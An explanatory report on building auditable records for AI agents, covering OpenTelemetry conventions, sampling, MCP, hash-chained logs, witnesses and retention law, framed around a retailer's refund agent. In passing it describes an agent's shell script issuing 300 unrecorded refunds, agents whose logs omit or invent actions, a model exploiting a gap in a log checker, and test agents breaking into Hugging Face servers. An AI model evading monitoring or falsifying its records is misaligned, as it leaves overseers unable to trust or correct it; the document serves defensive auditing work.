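The project's own notices show that OpenTelemetry moved its generative AI conventions to a separate repository. Ecosyste.ms' *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) lists the repository's creation date as 5 May 2026. Version 1.42.0 of the main conventions then deprecated the old definitions and left pointers to the new location. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers there, and the attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* now has "moved" in place of a stability level. Before the move, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* had the status "Development"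 and included a promise of a plan for the transition to a stable version.

Wang reports that the new repository also labels the conventions "Development" and had published no official release by 21 August. This is a vendor's account, but it matches the project's notices. By contrast, Shah's article still names `gen_ai.system` as part of the standard, although version 1.37 had already replaced it with `gen_ai.provider.name`, according to the database company Greptime (2026). The summaries in Datadog's monthly editions from July to October mention no release either, but they are short and could easily have omitted one. The evidence therefore suggests that the conventions are unfinished.

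The names in an auditor's records depend on when someone installed the recording software. OpenTelemetry's instructions are for older software to keep sending the names it already uses unless the operator sets an option for the latest experimental version. Two of the retailer's agents can therefore use different names even though both follow the instructions. A search for `gen_ai.provider.name` would find nothing in the older agent's records. According to slides from Observability Summit North America, such mismatches put zeros on a dashboard without causing an error. The retailer should store the version of the conventions with every trace.

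Rival sets of names add to the problem. The abstract for a 9 October talk at Open Source Summit Europe (2026) describes the field as fragmented and names OpenInference and OpenLLMetry, which use incompatible attribute names. But there are signs of convergence. Since May, OpenTelemetry's Collector, which receives records, can change them and forwards them to storage, has had a component that translates both sets into OpenTelemetry's names. Arize, the company behind OpenInference, has also offered its recording code to OpenTelemetry and accepts OpenTelemetry's names as the standard.

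Even with agreed names, someone has to find the right places in each framework's code to record spans, add the recording and maintain it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents do much of this work and engineers review it. A tool called Weaver checks whether the resulting records follow the conventions. A builder can run the same kind of check on a purchased agent instead of relying on the vendor's claim that it is compatible.

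### Prompts, arguments and results

Under the conventions, the content of a run is recorded only if the operator turns this on. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* lists prompts, the model's answers, tool calls and tool results as content that operators can choose to record in full. Content is left out by default to protect privacy. OpenTelemetry warns that messages probably contain personal data, and the refund run includes the customer's name, her address, her order and whatever she wrote about the water tank. Engineers looking for slow requests don't need any of this, yet they often have access to the same trace storage.

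When content recording is on, the auditor can find the refund amount in two places. The output of the third model call contains the requested amount, and the tool span contains the amount the harness used. If the first is €240 and the second is €150, some code between the model and the tool changed the request.

Not all products follow the opt-in default. Among the frameworks in Cloudflare's documentation, Think stores no messages or tool data unless a developer turns this on, while Flue stores messages, instructions, arguments and results unless a developer turns it off. A company that switches from Think to Flue could start collecting customers' addresses without anyone deciding to, and a company that switches from Flue to Think could lose evidence it relied on. One test run with an invented customer will show which setting applies.

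The retailer can also take a middle option and record only the data its rules depend on, such as the order number, the amount and the approval's identifier. The auditor can then check whether the refund complied with the €200 rule, but needs the context to see why the model proposed it.

The context can go into a separate store with fewer readers. Wang describes an opt-in event, `gen_ai.client.inference.operation.details`, that records the messages and settings of a model call separately from the main trace. Engineers could then use the trace while only auditors open the messages. Support for such events still varies by programming language, so some developers would have to build the separation themselves.

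Storing fingerprints instead of content protects less than it seems to. A fingerprint of a long context is useful only if a full copy exists elsewhere, and a refund amount can be worked out from its fingerprint. The tool accepts only 50,000 different amounts, so anyone with a computer can fingerprint them all and find the one that matches.

Redaction, which removes personal data before storage, can fail too. If the customer's message hides an instruction inside what looks like an address, a filter that deletes addresses would remove the one line that explains the agent's behaviour. In May, the Collector's components for filtering and changing records also began to ignore errors by default. A redaction rule that fails under that setting lets personal data through, whereas the old setting would have made the Collector drop the whole batch of records. The retailer has to decide whether it would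 rather harm customers' privacy or leave a gap in the audit.

Cost is rarely a good reason to leave out content for an agent this small. Each model call receives the whole context again, so the total grows faster than the number of calls. Suppose the first call has 3,000 tokens and each later one has 1,000 more. The refund run's five calls then contain:

3,000 + 4,000 + 5,000 + 6,000 + 7,000 = 25,000 tokens

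At about four bytes per token, that is 100 kilobytes per run, or 40 megabytes a day for 400 runs. A coding agent that makes 200 calls under the same assumptions would produce 20.5 million tokens, or about 82 megabytes, in a single run. It would make sense to store each message once and refer to it from later calls.

For an agent that pays out money, it is probably better to keep full content in a restricted store and only the necessary fields in the trace. Wang advises writing a policy before turning on content recording, covering which systems may record content, where it may go, how long it is kept and who can retrieve it. The conventions also allow software to shorten messages. Each shortened message needs a mark, or the auditor may think the model never saw the missing part.

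### What sampling loses

Busy services create more spans than their owners want to pay to store, so the owners often keep only a sample. If the retailer keeps a random 10% of its traces, about 360 of its 400 daily refund runs will have no stored trace. The auditor can expect to find traces for about four of the day's 40 large refunds.

Sampling is even more likely to lose part of the record when an incident involves several runs. Suppose a customer gets €240 in refunds through two runs of €120 each, to stay below the approval limit. If the sampler keeps 10% of runs and decides separately for each, the chance that both traces survive is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. A 10% sample is still useful for estimating how long a typical refund takes, because one ordinary run can stand in for another, but an auditor usually has to explain one particular payment, whose trace may be missing.

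Choosing runs more selectively helps if the sampler has the relevant information when it decides. Head sampling decides whether to keep a run as the run starts. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that should be available for that decision: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of these shows whether the run will end in a refund or how large the refund will be.

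Tail sampling waits for more of the run to arrive, so it can keep every trace with a `refund_order` span. But it can select refunds above €200 only if the span contains the amount, which again raises the question of what content to record. The sampler also has to wait long enough for the span to arrive. If it decides after one minute, while the supervisor is still considering the refund, the run looks like two harmless lookups.

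The Collector's tail sampler also holds unfinished traces in memory and loses them when it restarts. As of Datadog's May edition, any change to the Collector's settings caused a restart, so an administrator who adjusted an unrelated setting during the supervisor's six minutes could leave the auditor with only part of a trace. The project has accepted a plan to restart only the affected parts. Collector releases covered in Datadog's July edition added a component for dynamic sampling, but dynamic sampling still discards runs whose importance is not yet known.

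The retailer should therefore write its audit record before any sampling and keep it for every run that can change something outside the agent. Engineers can sample their own copy as they like. With ten spans per run and 400 runs a day, the complete record has only 4,000 spans a day, so dropping any would gain little.

### What MCP's July release changed for records

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) made it easier to follow a call from one system to another, but it also removed several things people could use to group or find records. The MCP project's post on the release candidate describes these changes, each of which affects what the retailer has to log.

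| Change | Effect on the record |
|---|---|
| Fixed names for trace-context fields | The agent and the tool server can put their spans in the same trace |
| MCP's own logging feature is deprecated | Servers should use OpenTelemetry or, if they run locally, the standard error output |
| Protocol sessions are gone | Nobody can group calls by a session number any more |
| The `tasks/list` call is gone | A client can't ask a server which long-running tasks exist |

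The old logging feature lets a server send log messages to the client over the same connection as its results. It still works, and it has to remain in every version published within a year of the July release, but new servers have little reason to adopt it. A local server can instead write to standard error, a text output that can be captured by the program that started the server. The refund server runs on the provider's machines and its standard error stays there, so the retailer gets the server's record of a refund only if the provider agrees to export it.

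Until July, a server could issue a session identifier, which the client had to repeat in a header of every later request. A gateway could use it to group a session's calls without reading their content. Now each request is independent, and any of the provider's machines can answer it. A server that needs to remember something returns its own identifier, such as a `basket_id`, which the model passes back as an argument in later calls. This makes the connection between calls visible to the model and to anyone who records arguments, but the trace doesn't include it when content recording is off. The retailer should put its run identifier and the trace identifier in its own log entry for every call.

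A server can answer a long-running tool call with a task handle, an identifier the client uses to check progress or cancel the task. The `refund_order` span might then end successfully after 0.4 seconds, before the money has moved. MCP's maintainers removed `tasks/list` because, without sessions, a server can't safely tell which tasks a client is allowed to see. If the harness crashes before it saves the handle, it can't list its tasks through MCP and has to look for the refund on the provider's statement.

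A server may now ask the user for information only while it is working on a request from the client. Earlier versions only recommended this restriction. It helps with attribution because, if the supervisor sees a question from the refund server, the auditor can look for the call that led to it.

### Following a trace to the refund provider

The trace-context fields come from a web standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). In the refund call, the client adds one line to the request's `_meta` field:

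```json
"traceparent": "00-7a1c0e5b9d3f48269b0e6c2d4f8a1b35-c41f7e2a90b35d68-01"
```

The first two digits give the version of the format. The long value identifies the trace, the next one identifies the retailer's `refund_order` span, and the final `01` means that the retailer's sampler chose to record this trace. The trace then crosses to the provider in four steps:

1. The harness opens the `refund_order` span, and the MCP client copies its identifiers into the request.
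2. The provider's server reads them and opens its own span, with the retailer's span as parent.
3. The server sends the context on to the payment system behind it, which adds another span.
4. Both companies send their spans to a store that the auditor can search, and the store joins them into one tree.

The first three steps depend on software that handles the context correctly. If the provider ignores the line, its server starts a new trace with an unrelated identifier. The retailer's tree ends at `refund_order`, and the provider's tree begins with a request whose origin isn't recorded. The auditor has to match the two by order number, amount and time, which works for a single €240 refund but is unreliable if the agent sent the same request twice.

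The fourth step depends on an agreement between the companies. A provider can handle every identifier correctly and still not share any of its spans, for good reasons such as other customers' privacy. Even then, if the provider stores the shared identifier beside the refund number, the retailer can ask for the record of a specific call. A contract that requires this is easier to obtain than access to the provider's monitoring system.

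Sampling can also leave a trace incomplete where it passes from the retailer to the provider. If the retailer keeps every run but the provider independently keeps a random 10%, nine in ten provider spans will be missing. The `01` means that the retailer is recording, but the provider does not have to record too.

The auditor can use the trace identifier to look up related records, but must establish the caller's identity from its credentials. Anyone who can send a request can copy an identifier from an old log, and the provider's server would place the new call in the old trace. A related field, `baggage`, carries caller-chosen values to every system along the route. The retailer shouldn't put a customer's name or an employee's number there, because the provider and its suppliers may store it.

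Model providers also hold part of the trace, especially for server tools that run on the providers' own machines. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic began a public beta in October 2026 that exports OpenTelemetry traces from its platform to the customer's own monitoring tools. The export covers Anthropic's basic programming interface, hosted agents and development kits. It gives the retailer a second record of its model calls, written by something other than its own harness. Before relying on the export, the retailer should run a server tool once and check what the trace includes about that run.

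### Recording in the harness, at a gateway or in the operating system

The harness is the natural place to start recording, because it has the context, the model's reply, the policy verdict and the approval. But it records only what its developers thought to record, and it stops recording when it crashes. A gateway, a server through which the company routes its model or tool requests, can record those requests independently of the harness. Recorders in the operating system or the network can also detect activity that never became a tool call.

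| Recorder | What it sees | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Context, proposed and refused calls, approvals, results | What a program does once a tool call has started it; anything the harness's code fails to record |
| Gateway | Requests that pass through it, with the credential, the time and, if it reads them, the contents | Tools that run inside the harness; requests by another route; server tools at the model provider |
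| Operating system | Programs that start, files they open and addresses they contact | The task, the rule and the approver; work on other companies' machines |
| Network | Addresses, times and amounts of data | Which program or run sent the data, in many cases; the contents of encrypted requests |

MCP's request headers let a gateway count the calls to `refund_order` without opening messages that contain personal data. If the provider has the refund amounts copied into the headers, the gateway can record them the same way.

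The 300 refunds that a script sent from the agent's shell show how the recorders complement each other. The harness recorded only the two calls that saved and ran the script. A gateway would have recorded nothing, because the script contacted the payment provider directly. A recorder in the operating system would have shown the shell starting a program and that program contacting the provider. It might have shown 300 connections, or one if the script reused the same connection, and encryption would normally have hidden the refund amounts.

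Such recording has become easier to install. OpenTelemetry's *Blog* (2026) announced version 1.0.0 of its eBPF instrumentation on 30 October. eBPF lets small programs run inside the core of Linux, so the tool can observe running applications without changes to their source code. According to Datadog, by October it could also add trace identifiers to services' existing logs. This could help connect the script's activity to the run, provided the identifier reaches the script. A program that the agent wrote a minute earlier probably won't pass the identifier on, and the auditor would then have to match the activity to the run by process number and time.

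A company whose agent has only a few fixed tools can do well with a harness record and a gateway. Once the agent has a shell, the company also needs a record from the operating system.

Any of these recorders can stop working without anyone noticing. An empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting, according to another post on OpenTelemetry's blog, published in November. The retailer can tell these apart by sending a test run through the agent every hour, with one order lookup and one refund on a test account. If the 03:00 run is missing from the gateway's log but present in the harness's, the retailer knows by morning which recorder failed and roughly when.

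## Keeping records that an outsider can check

An hourly test run can show that the retailer's recorders work, but it can't show that nobody changed their records afterwards. An administrator with access to the trace store could change the €240 refund to €150. The sampler may have dropped the run, and storage software routinely deletes old traces. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) points out that ordinary tracing tools assume the same party writes and reads the records.

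The retailer could use an append-only log, but it would still control the machine that runs the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that such a log doesn't remove the need to trust the operator. An outsider needs a tamper-evident log, which makes later changes visible, and some evidence that can't be rewritten by the retailer.

### Chaining the ten refund records

Suppose the retailer writes one audit record for each of the ten spans in the refund run. Record 1 marks the start of the run, record 7 contains the approved refund, and record 10 contains the closing summary. A hash chain links them with this formula:

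hᵢ = SHA-256(rᵢ ‖ hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is the content of record i, hᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the record before it, and ‖ joins the two. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into a 64-character fingerprint. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed value, such as 64 zeros, in place of the previous fingerprint.

Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier record. If someone changes the amount in record 7 to €150, the record's content no longer produces its stored fingerprint. If they also replace that fingerprint, the new one doesn't match the copy in record 8. Deleting record 7 causes a mismatch too, because record 8 still contains its fingerprint.

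But anyone who can write to the whole log can also repair the later links. The table shows what happens when an administrator deletes record 7 and recomputes the rest. The fingerprints are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Original record | Previous → own fingerprint | After deletion and recomputation |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Model requests the refund | 51c0 → 9ae4 | 51c0 → 9ae4 |
| 7. Refund of €240, approved and paid | 9ae4 → 20d7 | Deleted |
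| 8. Fourth model call | 20d7 → e813 | 9ae4 → 4b6f, now record 7 |
| 9. Email to the customer | e813 → 77a2 | 4b6f → d05c, now record 8 |
| 10. Closing summary | 77a2 → c3f9 | d05c → 1e38, now record 9 |

The new log has nine records, and every link is correct. The email may still mention a refund, but the administrator can rewrite that text too before recomputing the fingerprints. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds to write one chained record. At that speed, recomputing three records takes less than a millisecond, and recomputing a day's 4,000 records takes about 0.2 seconds.

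A digital signature on each record stops anyone without the signing key from doing this, but the retailer has the key and can sign the new records too.

### What a witness can expose

A witness is a party outside the operator's control that keeps the log's length and latest fingerprint. When the refund run ends, the retailer sends the witness the pair (10, c3f9). It doesn't have to send any customer data.

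If the retailer later produces the nine-record log, the auditor can see that a record is missing. The retailer could invent a tenth record to restore the count, but its fingerprint would not be c3f9. SHA-256 makes it practically impossible to find false content with that fingerprint.

The log keeps growing, so the auditor also has to check old pairs. Suppose the retailer deletes the refund from the log at noon and sends the witness a new pair at 13:00, computed from the altered log. The new pair will match the altered log, so an auditor who checks only that pair will miss the deletion. Checking the pair from the refund run will reveal it, because that pair will not match the altered log.

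The retailer can still rewrite anything it has not yet reported. If it reports once an hour and the refund run ends at 14:06, it has until 15:00 to replace the records. More frequent reports shorten this period. In an example from Bindschaedler and colleagues, an agent produces one record per second, so reporting after every 100 records leaves 100 seconds for changes.

The choice of witness depends on who has to be convinced. If the finance department is asking, the retailer's internal audit department may be enough, provided that the people who run the agent can't change the audit department's files. A customer has more reason to trust an outside timestamping service or a transparency log, which is a public append-only log that others can check. Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer a public blockchain for disputes between companies that have not agreed on a neutral party, but concede that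 a timestamping service or transparency log may be simpler and cheaper for companies that have.

The parties also have to know in advance which log and which witness to rely on. Otherwise the retailer could keep two logs with two witnesses and show the auditor whichever log suits it. A witness cannot restore lost content, so if the retailer loses its log, the pair (10, c3f9) shows only that ten records once existed.

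### halo-record as a working example

halo-record is a small open-source Python package that implements this design. Its developer is Brian Kuan, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. It records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals, one per line, in a file that anyone can check without a key or an account.

The package's page, *halo-record*, specifies how the software computes each record's fingerprint. The software takes the record, including the previous record's fingerprint but not its own, puts the JSON fields into the standard form defined in RFC 8785, and applies SHA-256. For the first record, the previous fingerprint is 64 zeros. A separate command sends the record count and latest fingerprint to a witness.

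The package includes a demonstration in which the user deletes a line and the report shows the damage. This is a useful first test, but it simulates only a careless attacker. A builder should also delete a record, recompute all later fingerprints, and confirm that the ordinary check passes and the comparison with the witness fails.

The page correctly explains that an operator might never write a record, but then wrongly presents the witness as the way to establish completeness. A witness can expose the removal of a record it has already counted, but it can't detect a refund that was never logged.

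To protect customers, halo-record stores a fingerprint and a redacted summary of each tool's arguments, never the raw values. The retailer would have to check that the summary contains the refund amount or store the amount elsewhere.

Kuan told Help Net Security that most adopters of halo-record so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out. He plans to fund it by selling a hosted witness service. The package is a good way to learn how a chained log works, but there is little evidence yet of how it performs in a large company.

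### Refunds that never enter the log

If a fault in the harness prevents it from ever writing record 7, the log has only nine records, the witness receives a count of nine, and every later check succeeds.

Zhao and colleagues turn this problem into a short proof using two possible histories. In one, the agent takes only permitted actions. In the other, it also takes a forbidden action and leaves it out of the log. The auditor receives the same log in both cases, so no method can confirm from the log alone that all the agent's actions were permitted. Signatures and witnesses don't help, because they cover the same incomplete records. The proof assumes that the operator can omit actions, which is the risk an outside auditor needs to guard against.

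Dai and colleagues showed the same limit in working software. They added a hash chain to the coding agent Aider and made Aider write false records. In 14 runs the records left out the model's reply, and in another 14 they included a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for having a second record. When the researchers altered one item in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records as altered, and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority among three people, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

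The researchers then kept a second log outside the harness. It recorded all messages between the harness and the model, the programs that started, and the files that changed. A program compared the two logs. An item that appeared only in the outside log had been omitted by the harness, and an item that appeared only in the harness's log had been invented or changed.

In the strictest test, the researchers set all the comparison rules before the runs began. The program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because a run's last tool output never goes back to the model. After the researchers added exceptions for such cases, only one false alarm remained.

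The program also had a gap, which a model given the rules exploited 35 times by copying a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record. The researchers changed one line of code so that each sentence in the outside log could support only one sentence in the record. The model then failed in all 50 further attempts.

These are strong results for a simple comparison, but the tasks lasted at most seven minutes and involved only five harnesses. The method assumes that the harness can't write to the outside log or reach the model by another route. It also assumes an honest operator, since the operator runs both logs. If the operator were the suspect, an auditor would need the model provider's own copies of the calls.

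The retailer can apply the same idea to payments. If the payment service numbers refund requests in sequence and the harness logs each number, a missing number shows that the harness left out a request. *HANSARD* (2026) uses similar numbering for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory and delegated work. Numbering works only on routes where something assigns the numbers, so a script that pays through another company leaves no gap in the sequence.

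The payment provider could also sign a receipt for each refund, as Figuera (2026) proposes in *Notarized Agents*. In his protocol, called Sello, the service that receives an agent's call signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. The retailer's agent can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the provider's key.

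In tests on a laptop, creating a 467-byte receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds, excluding the time to send it to a public log over the internet. Speed and size are therefore unlikely to prevent adoption, but Figuera admits that no service issued such receipts in May 2026 and that services have little reason to start.

Receipts can also be missing or false. An agent that acts through a service outside the scheme produces no receipt, and a provider that colludes with the retailer can sign a false one. A log operator can return only ten of an owner's twenty receipts, and all ten will pass every check. The owner would have to download the whole log or query several independent logs to find the others.

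### Research designs and their costs

The techniques behind these systems are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to work by Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta on dating digital documents. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey later used similar methods to protect log entries written before an attacker took over a machine. Certificate Transparency, a system for checking website certificates, then brought public append-only logs to the internet. An auditor can therefore be quite confident in the cryptography. The open questions are mostly about what agent systems should record and who should keep the records.

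NovaFabric seals a complete run in a signed package and adds a timestamp from an outside authority to show that the package existed by that time. *aiAuthZ* (2026) instead chains each login and permission decision as it happens. It also numbers the entries, so its checking software can distinguish a missing entry from a changed one. If someone with full access rewrites the entire log, aiAuthZ too can detect this only by comparing the log with a fingerprint stored elsewhere.

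The Agent Flight Recorder by Bindschaedler and colleagues is the most thoroughly measured of these designs. Each event has eight fields: the proposed action, the policy check, the human approval, what ran, its effects, the information used, the software versions and any delegation from another agent. A single record of the refund would therefore contain both the supervisor's approval and the payment.

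The recorder groups events into batches of 100 by default and builds a Merkle tree over each batch. It pairs up the events' fingerprints, computes a fingerprint for each pair, and repeats this with the new fingerprints until only one remains, which represents the whole batch. To show that one refund belongs to a batch of 100, the retailer needs to reveal only that record and seven fingerprints.

The researchers tested their system by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A plain chain exposed edits and deletions at every position except the last event, where no later event could reveal the change. Merkle trees exposed those changes too. Neither measure detected a second, internally consistent version of the log, which is the kind of fraud in the deleted refund example. The system detected it only by comparing the log with fingerprints on a public blockchain, which worked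 every time.

| Configuration | Typical time per event | Size per event |
|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 microseconds | 272 bytes |
| Log with a hash chain | 48.2 microseconds | 477 bytes |
| Full system | 47.6 microseconds | 512 bytes |

The full system adds about 27 microseconds per event to the time a plain log takes. The paper gives the added time as about 48 microseconds, but that includes the roughly 20 that a plain log already takes. Either figure is tiny next to a model call of several seconds. At 4,000 records a day, the retailer would store about 2 megabytes. At the fees the paper assumes, publishing one fingerprint for every 100 records would cost about 9 cents a day on a low-cost blockchain and about $275 a day on Ethereum's main network, so the choice of blockchain matters far more than the computing overhead.

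The structured fields also made records easier to search. In one invented incident, a text search for policy checks returned 79 results, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured field returned only the relevant one. The researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, so a real investigation could turn out differently.

The main workloads were artificial too. The team replayed only 38 events from real coding agents, and none was an approval or a delegation. The recorder also does not guarantee a complete record. If a refund bypasses the code that records events, the chain, the Merkle tree and the blockchain will all still be valid but will omit the refund. The researchers suggest running the gateway for tool calls in a protected area of the processor that can prove which code it is running. They have not built this, and it would not cover actions that bypass the gateway.

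Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) recommends keeping an agent away from its own records by giving the harness a credential that can add records but can't read, change or delete them. The agent's tools must also be unable to reach the store. If the refund agent has a shell with access to the log's database, restricting the harness's credential does little to protect the records.

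### Who has to keep logs

A company may keep logs to comply with a law, follow a voluntary standard, or obtain a private certificate. Sales material often lists all three together, but only the law applies whether or not the company has agreed to it.

| Source | Kind of rule | Who has to follow it | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Law | Developers of high-risk AI systems | A system that can record events automatically |
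| AI Act, Article 19 | Law | Developers of high-risk AI systems | Keeping the logs under their control for at least six months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Law | Organisations that use high-risk AI systems | Keeping the logs under their control for at least six months |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Voluntary standard, still a draft | Organisations that adopt it | Logging by AI systems |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary standard | Organisations that adopt it | A system for managing AI, with evidence that its controls work |
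| AIUC-1 | Private certificate | Companies that want the certificate | Tamper-evident logs of running agents, according to Kuan |

The EU AI Act's *Article 12* requires logs that help identify risks and major changes to a system and monitor it in use. It lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, which have to record the time of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the developer has to work out which events to log.

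Article 19 of the EU AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop a system, or have it developed, and offer or use it under their own name. Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system. A company that builds an agent for itself can be both. The duty to keep logs covers only those under each company's control, so if a supplier hosts the agent, the contract should settle who keeps which records.

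These articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, giving the late preparation of technical standards as one reason. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already fall under EU safety law. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that the amendment also clarified a grace period in Article 111(2), so companies with older systems should check whether it covers them.

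An agent that refunds coffee machines probably doesn't count as high-risk, so these articles would not require the retailer to keep the agent's logs. The articles probably would require it if the retailer used the same harness to screen job applicants, because employment is one of the listed fields. The classification depends on what the system is for, so the loop and the tools could be almost identical in both cases.

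These articles don't require a hash chain, a signature or a witness, even for a high-risk system, so a company could meet the six-month rule with a log that its own staff can edit. Someone who needs evidence against the company therefore has to ask for more than compliance with the AI Act.

ISO/IEC 24970 will be the international standard on logging by AI systems. According to Zhao and colleagues, it reached stage 50.20 on 28 August 2026, which means it was a final draft awaiting approval. A European standard on the same subject, prEN 18229-1, was also awaiting approval at the end of September. Suppliers can design their products with these drafts in mind but can't yet claim to meet a published standard.

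ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its responsibilities, procedures and reviews. A log can be evidence that these procedures work. But certification under the standard doesn't show that the log of a particular refund is complete.

The evidence about AIUC-1 is weaker. Kuan told Help Net Security that it now requires tamper-evident logs, but he develops software that would help companies meet such a requirement. A buyer should ask for the text of the requirement, the scope of the certificate and the name of the required witness. Without an outside witness, a vendor could call its log tamper-evident and still be able to recompute the entire chain.

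Several people are also trying to standardise the format of agent logs through the IETF, the body behind many internet standards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes JSON records with a SHA-256 chain and optional signatures. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) lists several competing proposals with similar features. Anyone can submit such a draft, and Sharif's expires in February 2027 unless he renews it. A builder should choose a format that can be exported to other formats.

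AIMS, another draft adopted by an IETF working group, requires audit records to be tamper-evident. Zhao and colleagues found that the draft's seven minimum fields include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect. A refund log could therefore meet the minimum without recording the amount.

### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

The customer data in a full record falls under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how long companies may keep such data and in many cases gives people the right to have it erased. Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act set a minimum retention period of six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

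A hash chain makes deletion harder. If the customer's message is part of record 5 and the retailer lawfully erases it, the record no longer matches its fingerprint. An outsider can't tell this deletion from an attempt to hide something.

The usual solution is to keep the content outside the chain. Record 5 then contains only a fingerprint of the message, and the message itself goes into an encrypted store. To erase the message, the retailer deletes it or destroys the encryption key. The chain still passes its check because record 5 has not changed. aiAuthZ works this way and adds an entry for each deletion, so an auditor can see when the content was removed.

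A fingerprint alone doesn't hide a refund amount, since anyone can fingerprint every possible amount and look for a match. The retailer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the content before computing the fingerprint. It stores that value with the content and deletes both together. Anyone who doesn't have the random value can't find the amount by guessing.

Encryption also lets the retailer show an auditor only part of the log. In the Agent Flight Recorder, each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys. The software derives these keys from one key for the whole batch. If a court orders the retailer to hand over the batch key, the recipient can read every event in the batch. Deleting only one event's key doesn't erase the event, because the retailer can derive the key again from the batch key. To erase the event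 for good, the retailer has to secure the other events under new keys and then destroy the batch key as well.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can still be linked to a person. An order number in the chain may be enough to identify the customer for as long as the retailer keeps her order. *aiAuthZ* states more confidently that erasure and an unbroken history can coexist. The chain does stay unbroken when a key is destroyed, but that doesn't settle the legal question.

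Redacting data before storage is simpler, because the retailer never keeps what it removes, but the redaction is irreversible. It suits data that no audit could need, such as passwords. The retailer can keep other data for a limited time, with a short retention period for messages and a longer one for order numbers, amounts and approvals.

### A refund questioned after 84 days

Suppose the €240 refund took place on 14 July 2026 and a supervisor first questions it on 6 October, 84 days later. She wants to know whether the model ever received the record of an earlier partial refund. The table shows which records would still exist under one possible set of retention periods.

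| Record | Kept for | On 6 October |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers' trace | 14 days | Deleted on 28 July |
| Model provider's copy of the calls | 30 days | Deleted on 13 August |
| Retailer's encrypted copy of each context | Six months | Available until 14 January 2027 |
| Chained audit records and the witness's pairs | Two years | Available |

Darinor reports that OpenAI's published API terms set a default retention period of 30 days, or zero for customers with a zero-retention agreement. Terms differ between products and can change, so the retailer has to check its own contract. It should also ask whether it can retrieve the stored calls, because a provider may keep data for its own purposes without giving customers access.

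The retailer's copy of the context contains the answer to the supervisor's question, and the witness's pairs show that nobody has changed that copy since July. But the pairs can't show that the harness saved the same context it sent to the model. The provider's copy could have settled this until 13 August. A zero-retention agreement protects customers' privacy, but under one, this independent record would never have been available.

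The retailer could have dealt with this in advance by checking its most important runs while the provider still had the data. With 40 large refunds a day and five model calls for each, that means comparing 200 calls a day with the provider's copies. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should make the comparison and add the result to the chained log. The retailer also has to save the provider's identifier for each call. Dai and colleagues used such identifiers to retrieve the copies in their experiment.

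If the retailer had kept its contexts for only 60 days, the auditor would have no copy. She could still compare the payment with the approval record, but she couldn't determine what the model had received. Zhao and colleagues recommend that auditors report such a question as undecidable and treat the lost record as a separate failure.

On 6 October, the retailer should suspend the deletion of every record connected to the agent and ask the provider for the calls it still has. The July run is gone, but if the fault continued into September, the provider may have copies of runs from 6 September onwards. It will delete the oldest of them within a day.

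## Reconstructing agent incidents from their records in 2026

The retailer's auditor has to explain one payment, and she knows from the start whose agent made it. Investigators of a larger incident may have to examine hundreds of runs, and the record may be split among several companies that don't know they each hold part of it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies had to compare their records to find out who was responsible.

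### Six steps for an investigator

1. Fix the time window. Start with the first event that someone can date reliably, then search further back until the records look normal. Move the start if an earlier trace turns up.
2. Preserve every party's logs. Suspend automatic deletion, copy the logs before anyone rebuilds a server, and ask model providers, tool providers and hosting companies to do the same. Note when each copy was made and who could have changed the original before then.
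3. Join the records. A trace identifier is best if both companies stored it. Otherwise, look for credentials, account names, server names or files that appear in both sets of logs. Then use an event that both sides recorded to compare their clocks.
4. Rebuild the sequence in one list, with the source of each entry. Mark the times and links that are inferred.
5. Test explanations. For each one, write down what the records should contain if it is true, and look for entries that would fit only one of them.
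6. State what is missing, including logs nobody kept, periods nobody examined and questions the investigator was not allowed to ask.

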